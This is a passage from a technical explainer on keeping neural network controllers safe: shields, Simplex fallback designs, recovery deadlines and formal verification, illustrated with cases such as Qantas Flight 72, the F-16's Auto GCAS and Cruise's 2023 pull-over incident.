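The reduction in unsafe steps is large, but a step counted as unsafe when the learned estimate was too low, not when the car hit something. If the network failed to recognise an obstacle, a dangerous step could be counted as safe. The theoretical guarantee covers only the average error rate over a long run, not any single decision, and it doesn't show that the learned safe policy is itself safe.

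The F-16 shield from the previous section, which Beirami and Islam tested, also uses past prediction errors to decide when to intervene. It predicts the airspeed about 0.6 seconds ahead for the throttle settings the engine can reach in one step. If none of these settings meets the requirement in the worst case, the shield chooses the one that comes closest.

All three versions of the controller met the requirement in every flight under normal conditions and mild disturbances. Under moderate disturbances, the conformal shield succeeded in all 20 flights, the simpler filter in 19 and the network alone in 18. The gap was wide only in the hardest case, where failure meant that the airspeed was more than 2% off target at some point in the last five seconds. The simulation varied only airspeed and engine power and held everything else at level flight. The results therefore support using this method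 to control speed, but they provide little evidence about whether it would prevent a crash.

### How shields fail

A shield can work as designed and still permit an accident if its model of the plant is wrong. If a surge can raise the tank's level by 3, opening the valve at 7 can cause an overflow even though the shield permits it. The car's Hamilton-Jacobi filter lets it come within 19 metres of the lead car at 30 m/s, assuming its brakes can deliver 6 m/s². If ice reduces this to 4 m/s² and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², the follower will hit it at a relative speed of about 12 m/s.

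Wrong measurements have the same effect. If the true gap is 60 metres but the sensor reads 70, the barrier function gives h = 16 instead of 6. The filter then permits an acceleration of up to 1.7 m/s² when it should require braking at 1.1 m/s². Subtracting the sensor's largest expected error from every reading prevents this, as long as the actual error is never larger.

Sometimes no permitted action remains, for instance when another driver cuts in sharply. In a test with pedestrians, Cano Córdoba and colleagues' shield occasionally reached such states because its model rounded positions and speeds, although the car never violated the safety requirement. A shield must still send a command in these states. TempestPy then permits only the lowest-risk actions. *FAITH* (2026) describes a learned filter that chooses the less harmful action when it finds no safe one, but the filter relies on an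 estimate, not a proof. When another driver cuts in, the obvious choice for the car behind is to brake as hard as possible. Where the options would harm different people, the choice should follow the ranking in the specification.

A system can also fail by staying safe while doing almost nothing. In Huriot and colleagues' second experiment, the unfiltered car reached 5.9 goals per run, while the filtered cars reached about one. Robotics researchers call an extreme version of this the "freezing robot" problem. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that took the exit ramp because they couldn't find a safe opportunity to merge. To restrict the car less, a filter can assume that other drivers will behave more reasonably, but its safety guarantee then usually depends on them doing so.

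A shield can also enforce progress. Yüksel and colleagues use a barrier function that measures time instead of distance. Suppose a drone has 60 seconds to reach a charger that is 200 metres away and may move off at up to 2 m/s. The drone flies at 10 m/s, but wind may slow it by up to 2 m/s. In the worst case it has to cover 200 + 2 × 60 = 320 metres at 8 m/s, which takes 40 seconds and leaves 20 seconds for other work. When the spare time runs out, the shield steers the drone to the charger. The team tested the method only in simulation and assumed a robot that can change direction instantly, which a car cannot do.

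A network can also come to rely on its shield. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that adding a shield before training worked better than adding it only afterwards. But a network trained behind a perfect shield never experiences a crash, so it may never learn to avoid one. If its reward depends only on speed, it might accelerate hard in heavy traffic and leave all the braking to the shield. Its results would look excellent until a false reading of 70 metres caused the shield to let an unsafe command through.

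*FAITH* trains the network on the task reward alone, which separates performing the task from keeping it safe but gives the network little incentive to avoid unsafe actions. Hsu and colleagues describe an alternative in which the reward also includes the safety value, so the filter intervenes less often. With either approach, engineers can test the network in simulation with the filter switched off, and can count how often the filter intervenes in normal use. If the filter does most of the braking, it has in effect become the controller, and the network provides no second layer of protection.

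### Qantas Flight 72

A protective layer can also cause harm by overriding a safe command. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its flight control computers suddenly pushed the nose down. The computers used no machine learning. The main source is *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator.

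The computers protect the aircraft against stalling, which happens when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. Three units measured this angle, called the angle of attack. The computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2, and compared each with the median of all three. If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than a second, they stopped using that unit. Otherwise they accepted its next reading after the 1.2 seconds as valid.

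A faulty unit 1 began sending short bursts of false data. Airbus later reconstructed the first dive in simulation:

1. The true angle was about 2.3 degrees. A false spike from unit 1 made the computers hold that value for 1.2 seconds.
2. The spike ended within a second, so the computers did not reject the unit.
3. A second spike, of 50.6 degrees, was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out. The computers accepted it and averaged it with the correct reading from unit 2, which gave about 26 degrees.
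4. Two protective functions responded to the apparent stall. One moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that tilt the aircraft, by 4 degrees and the other by 6.

The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but for about 1.8 seconds this had no effect. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below level, and people not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed safely.

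The median of the three readings would have stayed near 2.3 degrees during the spikes. The computers already used the median to detect disagreement, but the protection did not act on it. Peer review, safety analysis, simulation and testing during development had all missed the problem. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, and the failure rate was within the certification limit for an event of this severity. Airbus later redesigned the calculation.

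Limits on the protective functions made a worse outcome unlikely. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only after the high reading had lasted 2 seconds, and by then the computers would have rejected a faulty unit. The other function worked only at high speed with the landing gear and flaps retracted, so it could not act during a normal approach.

The following car needs similar limits. If its radar falsely reads 10 metres instead of 60, the barrier function requires braking at 15 m/s², so the car brakes as hard as it can on an open motorway. The specification would prevent this with its rule that a camera must confirm an object before the car brakes harder than 3 m/s², but the car would then have to keep a longer following distance.

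## Handing over to a fallback controller

When correcting single commands is no longer enough, for example because the radar has failed, the car needs a fallback controller that takes over completely.

### The Simplex architecture

Most fallback designs follow the Simplex architecture. According to Nesti and colleagues, engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating software while a system runs. It has three parts:

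- The advanced controller performs well but comes with no guarantee. Here it is the neural network.
- The baseline controller is simpler, and engineers have good reason to trust it. In the car, it might do nothing except brake in a straight line.
- The decision module determines which controller's command reaches the plant.

According to *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, designs that hand over to a fallback controller are emerging as a way to bring machine learning into aircraft, and NASA and the standards body ASTM have each published guidelines on them.

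The decision module depends on the recoverable region, the states from which the baseline can still prevent harm. This region is usually smaller than the safe set, because the baseline may use only some of the available actions. If a car is travelling at 30 m/s and is 60 metres from a stationary lorry, a baseline that only brakes cannot prevent a collision, but one that also steers might.

A monitor that reacts only after the system has left the recoverable region is too late, even if nothing has collided yet. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) makes this point about learned control of mobile phone networks. It adds that the baseline needs more authority than the learned controller, or it cannot undo what that controller did. The car meets this condition if the learned controller may accelerate or brake at no more than 2 m/s² and the baseline may brake at 6 m/s².

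### Where the car has to switch

Suppose the car is approaching a stationary lorry at 30 m/s and the network fails to brake. Braking at 6 m/s², the baseline needs 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. If the handover takes 0.3 seconds, including the time for the brakes to build up pressure, the car covers another 9 metres first. The decision module must therefore switch by the time the lorry is 84 metres away.

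The module also has to look one control cycle ahead. If it checks ten times a second, the car covers 3 metres between checks. At 86 metres the baseline could still stop the car in time, but by the next check the lorry would be 83 metres away, which is too close. The module therefore has to switch at any reading below 87 metres, or slightly earlier if the network is accelerating the car.

The calculation depends heavily on the road. The last column of this table assumes that the handover begins at 84 metres.

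| Braking the road allows | Distance needed, with the delay | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 84 m | No impact |
| 5 m/s² | 99 m | 12 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 122 m | 17 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 159 m | 21 m/s |

On a wet road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², the baseline controller would take over as designed and still hit the lorry at 17 m/s, or about 62 km/h.

If engineers set the switch at 122 metres in all weather, the baseline would often interrupt a network that was about to brake properly. Gentle braking at 4 m/s² on a dry road needs 113 metres, so the baseline would take over before the network had started braking. Adjusting the distance to the estimated grip would help, but that estimate is uncertain. A simpler remedy is to drive more slowly in the rain. At 24 m/s the car needs only 79 metres to stop on the wet road, so a switch at 84 metres still works.

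### Proving that the baseline can recover

For a braking car, a single formula gives the recoverable region. Other plants need a more general method. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) uses a barrier certificate. This is a formula like the barrier functions of the previous section, but it proves that one particular controller, the baseline, keeps the plant safe from every state where the formula's value is positive.

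The same formula supplies the switching rule:

1. From the certificate's present value and its rates of change, predict its value one control step ahead under the network's command.
2. Subtract the largest error that this prediction could have.
3. Switch to the baseline if the result is zero or less.
4. Switch also if any measurement could leave the range in which the error limit holds.

The team tested this on a simulated microgrid, a small power network with its own solar panels, battery and diesel generator. A neural network had to keep the voltage from the solar panels within 3% of 480 volts. The baseline was a droop controller, a conventional design that responds in proportion to the error.

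To test whether the rule switched needlessly early, the team replaced the network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, the module switched at 492.1 volts, about three control steps (9 milliseconds) before the voltage would have exceeded the limit of 494.4. The real network never triggered a switch in 100 runs on each of three grid layouts, so the safeguard did not reduce performance in normal use. In the simplest layout, the network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds, compared with 102.3 for the baseline.

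A margin of 9 milliseconds is still thin. The decision module and the baseline ran inside the simulator, while the network ran on a computer off campus, with a round trip of 4.3 milliseconds. If the baseline had also run off campus, that delay would have used up about half the margin. The proof also assumes an accurate model of the plant. A later version, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, allows an approximate model with a known limit on its error.

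### Checking the baseline during operation instead

When a baseline is too complicated for such a proof, a designer can have the decision module check each recovery plan as the system runs, much as the predictive filter in the previous section does.

Here, though, the baseline proposes a new plan every cycle and can be any program, even a second neural network. If its plan is bad, the module rejects it and carries out the last plan that passed.

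*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares switching rules computed in advance with checks made at run time. The rules take little processing time but switch too early if the certificate covers only a small region. The checks give the advanced controller more freedom but may not finish in time on a small onboard processor. For the car, a straight stop is so easy to simulate that the run-time check looks like the better choice. The case for a precomputed rule is stronger for a converter that needs a command every 3 milliseconds.

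*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) addresses robots that operate near their physical limits, where accurate models are hardest to build. Its method certifies only the recovery manoeuvre and does not interfere with the robot's fast behaviour while a certified recovery is still possible. This greatly reduces the modelling work, but the recovery model must still be accurate in the extreme states that the fast behaviour produces, such as when a car is already sliding sideways.

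### When to hand control back

In the original Simplex design, the advanced controller stayed off until a person switched it back on. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control automatically. To prevent rapid switching between the two controllers, it requires a larger safety margin before switching back. The paper's simulated rover, at its full speed of 0.8 m/s, switches to the baseline controller when the next command would bring it within 41 centimetres of an obstacle. The advanced controller regains control only when every obstacle is at least 81 centimetres away.

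A different rule for returning control was used in a simulation of an artificial pancreas, a device that gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The system simulates the network for the next ten steps and returns control to it if no further switch would occur. The baseline can only turn off the pump, because nothing can remove insulin already in the patient's body. It must therefore take over well before the patient's blood sugar gets too low.

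Neural Simplex also retrains the network while the baseline is in control. The system keeps computing the network's commands without applying them, simulates what each would have done, and penalises those that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region. The baseline had to take over in 456 of 10,000 rover runs. In separate tests without the baseline, from 1,000 starting points, the original network issued an unrecoverable command in 100 runs and reached its target in 865. After retraining, it issued an unrecoverable command in 8 and reached its target in 970. Three million extra samples of ordinary training helped less than the 71,000 retraining updates, probably because the updates concentrated on situations the rover had met.

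A test with a balancing pendulum supports the earlier warning that a network can come to rely on its shield. When the baseline's safe commands replaced the network's mistakes during training, the trained networks issued unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs. Networks penalized for their mistakes never issued unrecoverable commands.

Retraining a car's network on the road would be harder to justify than these results suggest. The baseline would still protect the car, but each car would soon have a different network that nobody had tested. Engineers can get much of the benefit by collecting data from takeovers in many cars, using it to retrain one network, and testing that network before release.

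The reason for the takeover should also determine when it ends. If another driver cut in, the network can resume control once the gap is back. If the radar failed, a large gap reading can't be trusted, so the baseline should keep control until the car has stopped and the radar has been checked independently.

### Recovery deadlines

A fallback that never returns control can also keep a capable controller from handling faults it could recover from. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, trained a controller for a simulated spacecraft to infer faults in its own actuators and adapt. It recovered from 97.8% of faults that made an actuator push the wrong way, while a conventional controller with no knowledge of the fault never recovered. But a shield that switched to a safe holding mode and stayed there could prevent the adaptive controller from making these recoveries.

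Shojaei's remedy is a recovery deadline based on conformal prediction, which sets thresholds from past errors. Suppose (with invented numbers) that engineers record 99 successful recoveries and that the 95th shortest took 8 seconds. The shield then waits 8 seconds after a new fault before it takes over. That is long enough in at least 95% of recoverable cases if the new fault resembles the old ones. In the spacecraft simulation, the controller stayed 94.5% autonomous, and the shield still took over when the controller failed to recover.

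The wait is safe only if the baseline could still recover at the end of it. There may be time to wait 8 seconds on a slowly turning spacecraft, but there is none in a car 84 metres from a lorry. Unfamiliar faults are also a problem, since even a retrained version of Shojaei's controller recovered only 57 to 67% of the time from faults outside the range in its training.

The baseline controller can also have a deadline. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) designs backup controllers that must return the plant to the advanced controller's normal region within a set time, while staying inside the larger safe region. This suits a plant that has to keep running, but in the car the baseline may have to end the trip instead.

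### Stopping or continuing to operate

An automated vehicle that cannot continue should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as being parked off the road. The best one available depends on what still works. The car in the example might have these options, again with invented numbers:

| Fallback | Time it takes from 30 m/s | What it needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane, braking at 3 m/s² | 10 seconds | Brakes and enough steering to stay in lane | Traffic from behind |
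| Stop on the hard shoulder | About 20 seconds | Steering and a view to the side | A person or vehicle already there |
| Drive 2 km to an exit at 15 m/s | Over 2 minutes | Almost everything | A second failure on the way |

A fallback controller that can take a car to a better stopping place, such as the shoulder, has to resemble the system it replaces, which makes it as hard to verify. Designers can layer fallbacks so that the car aims for the shoulder but stops in its lane if it can no longer see to the side. This helps only if the car correctly identifies which fallback it needs.

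Some plants have no safe way to stop. An aircraft has to keep flying, and a microgrid that is cut off from the main grid has to hold its voltage or its customers lose power. Turning off an insulin pump prevents an overdose but becomes dangerous after some hours. In these cases the fallback must control the plant adequately until repair or human help arrives, and its designers have to test it over periods that long.

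### Shared sensors, processors and power

If a faulty radar wrongly reports an open road, the network will drive on. A decision module and a baseline controller that use the same radar will not detect the error. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) argues that drawing the controllers separately in a diagram does not show that they are independent. Engineers also have to examine shared sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory.

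Shared causes of failure can make it much more likely that the network and the fallback both miss an obstacle. Suppose the network misses one obstacle in 10,000 and the fallback misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both miss one obstacle in 10 million. If just 1% of the network's misses have a cause that makes the fallback miss the obstacle too, both miss about one in 900,000.

A second copy of the same software would not help much, because it would have the same design faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor. The fallback could, for instance, measure distance with lidar, which uses laser light, and take power from a second battery. But separate parts can interfere with each other, as the two radars on Uber's test car did.

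*Certified Control for Self-Driving Cars* (Jackson, DeCastro and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to keep the trusted part simple, so that it doesn't need a full perception system. The main controller must supply evidence that its next action is safe, such as a selection of laser readings that show a clear lane. A small interlock checks the evidence and intervenes if it is inadequate. This works only if the main controller cannot alter the readings it submits.

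In January 2026, Nvidia presented its driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a production car. Nvidia described an end-to-end AI system that does the main driving, with a conventional safety system running in parallel. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that an evaluator gives control to the AI system when confidence is high and otherwise falls back to the conventional one. The software is driver assistance, so a person must still supervise it.

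Used on its own, a switch based on confidence is weaker than a Simplex rule, because a network can be confident and wrong. In the lorry example, the Simplex decision module would switch at 87 metres however confident the network was. An assessor of such a car would therefore want to know whether the conventional system can override a confident network, and which cameras, chips and power supplies the two share.

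### Keeping the fallback in working order

A fallback that rarely acts can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose it develops a hidden fault on average once in 10,000 hours. If a mechanic tests it every 1,000 hours, a fault will go undetected for 500 hours on average, and the fallback will be out of order about 5% of the time. An automatic test before every two-hour trip would reduce this to 0.01%, provided the test can detect the fault.

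No single test covers everything. The car can apply its brakes lightly before setting off, which checks the wiring and the pressure but not whether the brakes can deliver 6 m/s². It can also compute the fallback's commands throughout the trip and compare them with the network's, which would reveal a crashed program or a dead sensor but not a fault in the handover. To find handover faults, engineers have to trigger real handovers on a test track with sensors deliberately disabled, and perhaps occasionally on an empty road. These tests should include difficult cases, such as a failure halfway through a lane change.

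### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the student pilot in the previous section, is the best-documented success of this kind of design. Auto GCAS is a conventional system that acts as the fallback, and the pilot has the role of the advanced controller.

Hobbs and colleagues classify the system as a Simplex design with an implicit recoverable region. The aircraft's computer repeatedly predicts the path of a recovery, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up, and compares that path with a digital terrain map instead of relying on a precomputed list of recoverable states. The system carries out the recovery when further delay would bring the path too close to the ground.

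The designers of the ground-collision avoidance system ranked three requirements in order: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because fighter pilots often fly low and dive on purpose, and an unexpected pull-up could ruin a mission or endanger a nearby aircraft. Pilots would also stop trusting a system that often pulled up unexpectedly. Under the rule against nuisance activation, the system "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions," according to the U.S. Air Force. Defence Blog reports that pilots can also override it.

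The system therefore waits until almost the last moment. In its first save, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it pulled an aircraft out of a steep strafing dive a fraction of a second before impact. In two later cases described by Popular Science, pilots passed out over Nevada and the system acted at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

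Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* says the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 F-16s, and says the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. These crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, so even a somewhat lower success rate would save many lives. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the Navy would begin fitting it to two more types of aircraft.

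The saves are strong evidence because several of the pilots were unconscious and would almost certainly have died otherwise. The number of saves does not show how often the system pulled up needlessly or failed to prevent a crash, but testers had many chances to find both kinds of error before the system entered service. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they had flown about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours.

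Auto GCAS also has an easier task than a car's fallback. The ground does not move, the map shows where it is, and pulling up is nearly always the right response.

### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a fallback manoeuvre seriously injured someone. The car belonged to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and had nobody inside. Cruise's recall report to NHTSA, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' suspension order and an investigation that Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent describe the sequence:

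1. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane.
2. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her, ran over her and stopped.
3. Its software wrongly classified the event as a side collision. For that kind of collision, the programmed response was to pull over out of traffic.
4. The car moved off again with the pedestrian underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet and reached about 7 mph before it stopped for good.

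Cruise used learned models to recognise objects, but its engineers had chosen the rule that linked a side collision to pulling over. The rule made sense for most minor collisions, since a stationary car blocks traffic and drivers behind may hit it. In this case the car had already stopped, and staying there would have been the safer minimal risk condition.

One of the side cameras showed the pedestrian's lower legs throughout. Exponent found that the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

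Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after a collision like this one. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so ordinary test driving would find such a fault very slowly. Engineers could have looked for it directly by asking what would make each fallback manoeuvre harmful. Pulling over after a crash, for example, is obviously harmful if a person is under the car.

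The California regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed the company had withheld information about the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that staff had relied on a video to show regulators what happened and had not described the second movement themselves. Connection problems interrupted some of the showings. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

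A fallback manoeuvre relies on assumptions that the car should check before it moves. After any collision that might involve a person, it could stay still until its sensors or a remote assistant confirm that nobody is underneath or close by. On a city street, a false alarm would mostly cause delay. On a motorway the car could not safely wait that long, so the designer needs sensors that can check under and around it within seconds.

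## Proving properties of a neural network controller

Cruise estimated that its pull-over fault could cause a serious injury at most once every 10 million miles, so ordinary test driving would rarely have revealed it. A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, however rare. Engineers can prove a property of the network alone, such as a limit on its commands, but to show that the car never hits anything, they need closed-loop verification, which proves properties of the network and the plant acting together over time.

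### Bounding what a network can output

Many networks consist of little more than additions, multiplications by fixed weights, and ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Take a tiny network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2).

Suppose y is an acceleration and engineers want to prove that it never exceeds 0.5. Testing cannot settle this, because there are infinitely many inputs. The simplest way to cover them all is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value at each stage:

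1. x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1.
2. x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, and so does its ReLU.
3. y therefore lies between 0 − 2 = −2 and 1 − 0 = 1.

This bound is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 0.5. For y to reach 1, the first ReLU would have to output 1 while the second outputs 0, and no pair of inputs produces both values. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately, even though they share their inputs.

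Linear bound propagation keeps that link by using straight lines as bounds. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. The second ReLU simply equals x1 + x2, because that sum is never negative. Therefore

y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 − (x1 + x2) = 0.5 − 0.5x1 − 1.5x2.

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 0.5 when both inputs are 0, so the requirement holds. In a bigger network, a program makes the same kind of substitution layer by layer.

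If the limit were 0.1, this bound would also be too loose. Branch and bound then divides the problem into cases. When x1 is at least x2, y = (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2) = −2x2. When x1 is smaller, y = −(x1 + x2). Neither expression can exceed 0, so y ≤ 0 for all inputs. The program splits any undecided case again, and stops when it has proved every case, found an input that breaks the requirement, or run out of time.

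The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with case splitting. It adjusts the slopes of its bounding lines (the α) to tighten them, and uses further multipliers (the β) so that each split improves the bounds. A network with 300 ReLUs could in principle need 2³⁰⁰ cases, so the verifier has to use the bounds to settle most of them before splitting that far. According to Li and colleagues, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of cases at once.

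### How large a network the tools can handle

The main comparison of neural network verification tools is a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, in which seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems. Most of the networks related to control were small.

| Problem set | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs |
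|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stabilises a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 |
| cersyve | Certifies safety in nine control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft which way to turn | 13,000 | 5 |
| ml4acopf | Predicts settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifies photographs | 138 million | 150,000 |

The time limits for each set of problems could total at most six hours, which left about two minutes for each ACAS Xu problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main track, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437. These totals do not show how often a tool would succeed on a working controller, because the people who proposed the problems chose them to be informative. For some image networks, they left out every case that a basic method could prove.

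Verifiers are software and can be wrong. The competition's organisers gave 10 points for a right answer and subtracted 150 for a wrong one. They found no wrong answers from α,β-CROWN, 5 from NeuralSAT and 2 from CORA, though some of these may have been cases of missing counterexamples. One set of problems is designed to catch such errors. Its networks all break their requirements, but in places that the usual searches tend to miss, so a verifier that claims a proof probably has a bug.

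The power-grid problems concern AC optimal power flow, which means finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within the grid's limits. A network can predict the answer, and the verifier has to show that, when demand varies around a known case, the prediction still roughly balances supply and demand and keeps line flows, generator outputs and voltages within or close to their limits. The proposers acknowledge that their variations in demand do not exactly match physical laws. Even with realistic variations, the proof would cover one prediction at a time and not how the grid responds afterwards.

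The DIII-D tokamak network, with its 38,000 weights, is not large by these standards, but its 132 inputs and the physics of the plasma would make a closed-loop proof much harder than one would expect from the number of weights.

### Following the car step by step

A network can satisfy a sensible requirement at every moment and still cause a crash. Suppose engineers prove that a network controlling a car always brakes fully when an obstacle is less than 25 metres away. At 30 metres per second the car needs 75 metres to stop, so it would still hit a stationary lorry. To rule out such crashes, the proof also has to model how the car moves.

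The usual method computes a reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in after a given time:

1. Start with all the states in which the car might begin.
2. Bound the commands that the network could give in those states.
3. Use the plant model to find every state that could follow one step later.
4. Check that none of them is unsafe, then repeat from step 2.

Exact sets are usually too hard to compute, so the program uses slightly larger ones. If the larger sets contain no unsafe state, the car is safe. But the excess can grow at every step.

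Suppose (with invented numbers) that the car aims for a gap of 45 metres, starts with one between 43 and 47, and halves any error each second. The table compares the true range with the range found by bounding the gap and the network's correction separately.

| Time | True range of the gap | Range when bounded separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 43 to 47 m | 43 to 47 m |
| 1 s | 44 to 46 m | 42 to 48 m |
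| 2 s | 44.5 to 45.5 m | 40.5 to 49.5 m |
| 3 s | 44.75 to 45.25 m | 38.25 to 51.75 m |
| 6 s | 44.97 to 45.03 m | 22.2 to 67.8 m |

At the start, the network's correction can shorten or lengthen the gap by up to one metre. A program that doesn't track which correction belongs to which gap must allow for the network shortening a 43-metre gap by another metre, when in fact the network would lengthen it. After six seconds, the program can no longer rule out a gap below the 25-metre minimum, although the true gap is within 3 centimetres of its target. The program then returns "unknown". Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that this result can occur with a safe system as well as an unsafe one.

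Keeping the link between the gap and the correction solves the problem in this example, because the new error is then half the old one. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies the idea to whole journeys. The paper's program, CLIPPER, joins the network and the plant model for every time step into one calculation and passes linear bounds through all of it. When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits either a ReLU or the range of one of the plant's variables. Earlier tools that kept the link this way had to solve optimisation problems that took too long for large networks.

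The shape of the sets also matters. If the true set is a thin diagonal strip and the program can store only upright boxes, each box includes a lot of empty space, which the next step treats as states the system could reach. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured this effect for a simulated rover with a neural network controller. They used a fine grid to compute the states from which the rover might hit an obstacle, then compared the result with that of NNV, a tool that passes sets from step to step. NNV's danger zone was 1.9 times as large as the grid's when the rover drove for half a second and 3.2 times as large after 2.5 seconds. The grid method is more precise, but it is practical only for systems with few variables, as explained in the section on shields.

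Curved functions also make the computed bounds wider than the true range. Most tools replace a curve with a Taylor polynomial, which is very accurate near one point but can be useless further away. Xie and Alanwar use Chebyshev polynomials, which spread their accuracy over the whole range. For one standard test curve, the Taylor bounds were about 30 million times wider than the true range, while the Chebyshev bounds were 1.3 times wider. The change turned some "unknown" results into proofs, but it makes no difference when the plant's equations are already polynomials.

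A simpler remedy is to divide the starting states into smaller groups and check each one. Splitting each variable's range into ten parts produces 100 groups for two variables and a million for six.

Fewer teams work on closed-loop tools than on tools that verify networks alone. EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026) lists 12 benchmarks and four tools, one fewer than the year before, in the latest ARCH competition for neural network controllers. For a controller too large for these tools, engineers can prove properties of the shield or the fallback controller instead. For example, the braking calculation in the previous section holds whichever network the car uses.

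### Proofs without a time limit

A reachable set for the next 20 seconds covers only those 20 seconds, but it can sometimes be used to prove that a property holds forever. In the example, every gap between 43 and 47 metres leads to one between 44 and 46 metres. Because the second range lies inside the first, the same reasoning applies at every later step, and the gap always stays between 43 and 47 metres.

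Engineers can also use a Lyapunov function to prove that a controller moves a system toward its target. The function, V, acts like a measure of energy. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and engineers have to prove that it falls at every step until the system reaches the target. For a controller that keeps a car at a set gap behind the car ahead, V could be the square of the error in the gap. If V falls at every step, the error shrinks too, so the car moves closer to the set gap.

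A verifier checks this condition for every state in a chosen region. Close to the target, however, V is almost zero both before and after a step, so the verifier's bounds cannot separate the two values. Li and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance. Their sample program requires V after a step to be less than 0.9 times its previous value plus one millionth. V then ends up at no more than about one hundred-thousandth, though it need not reach zero.

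The proof must also show that the system stays in the region the verifier checked, because V could fall while the system leaves it. Engineers ensure this by choosing a level of V such that every state below it lies inside the region. Since V does not rise, a system that starts below that level stays below it, and therefore inside the region.

Finding V for a complicated plant is hard, so researchers often train a second network as V. When the verifier finds a state where the condition fails, they add it to the training data and try again. Barrier functions, which a shield uses to correct commands, can also prove that a particular network always keeps the plant in the safe set. The cersyve problems in the competition are of this kind and require the proof to hold everywhere in a bounded state space, whereas most of the other problems cover only small regions around known inputs.

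These proofs have so far covered small systems. The quadrotor problem also replaces the equations of flight with a small neural network that approximates them, which makes the proof easier. The proof shows that the approximation is stable, so applying the result to a real drone would take a separate argument about how much the drone differs from the approximation.

### Controllers that use cameras

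Proofs for controllers that use cameras need a limit on what the images can look like or on how wrong the network's estimates from them can be. Lin and colleagues limit the errors for an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing, and a simple formula uses those estimates to steer. The aircraft fails if it strays 10 metres from the line.

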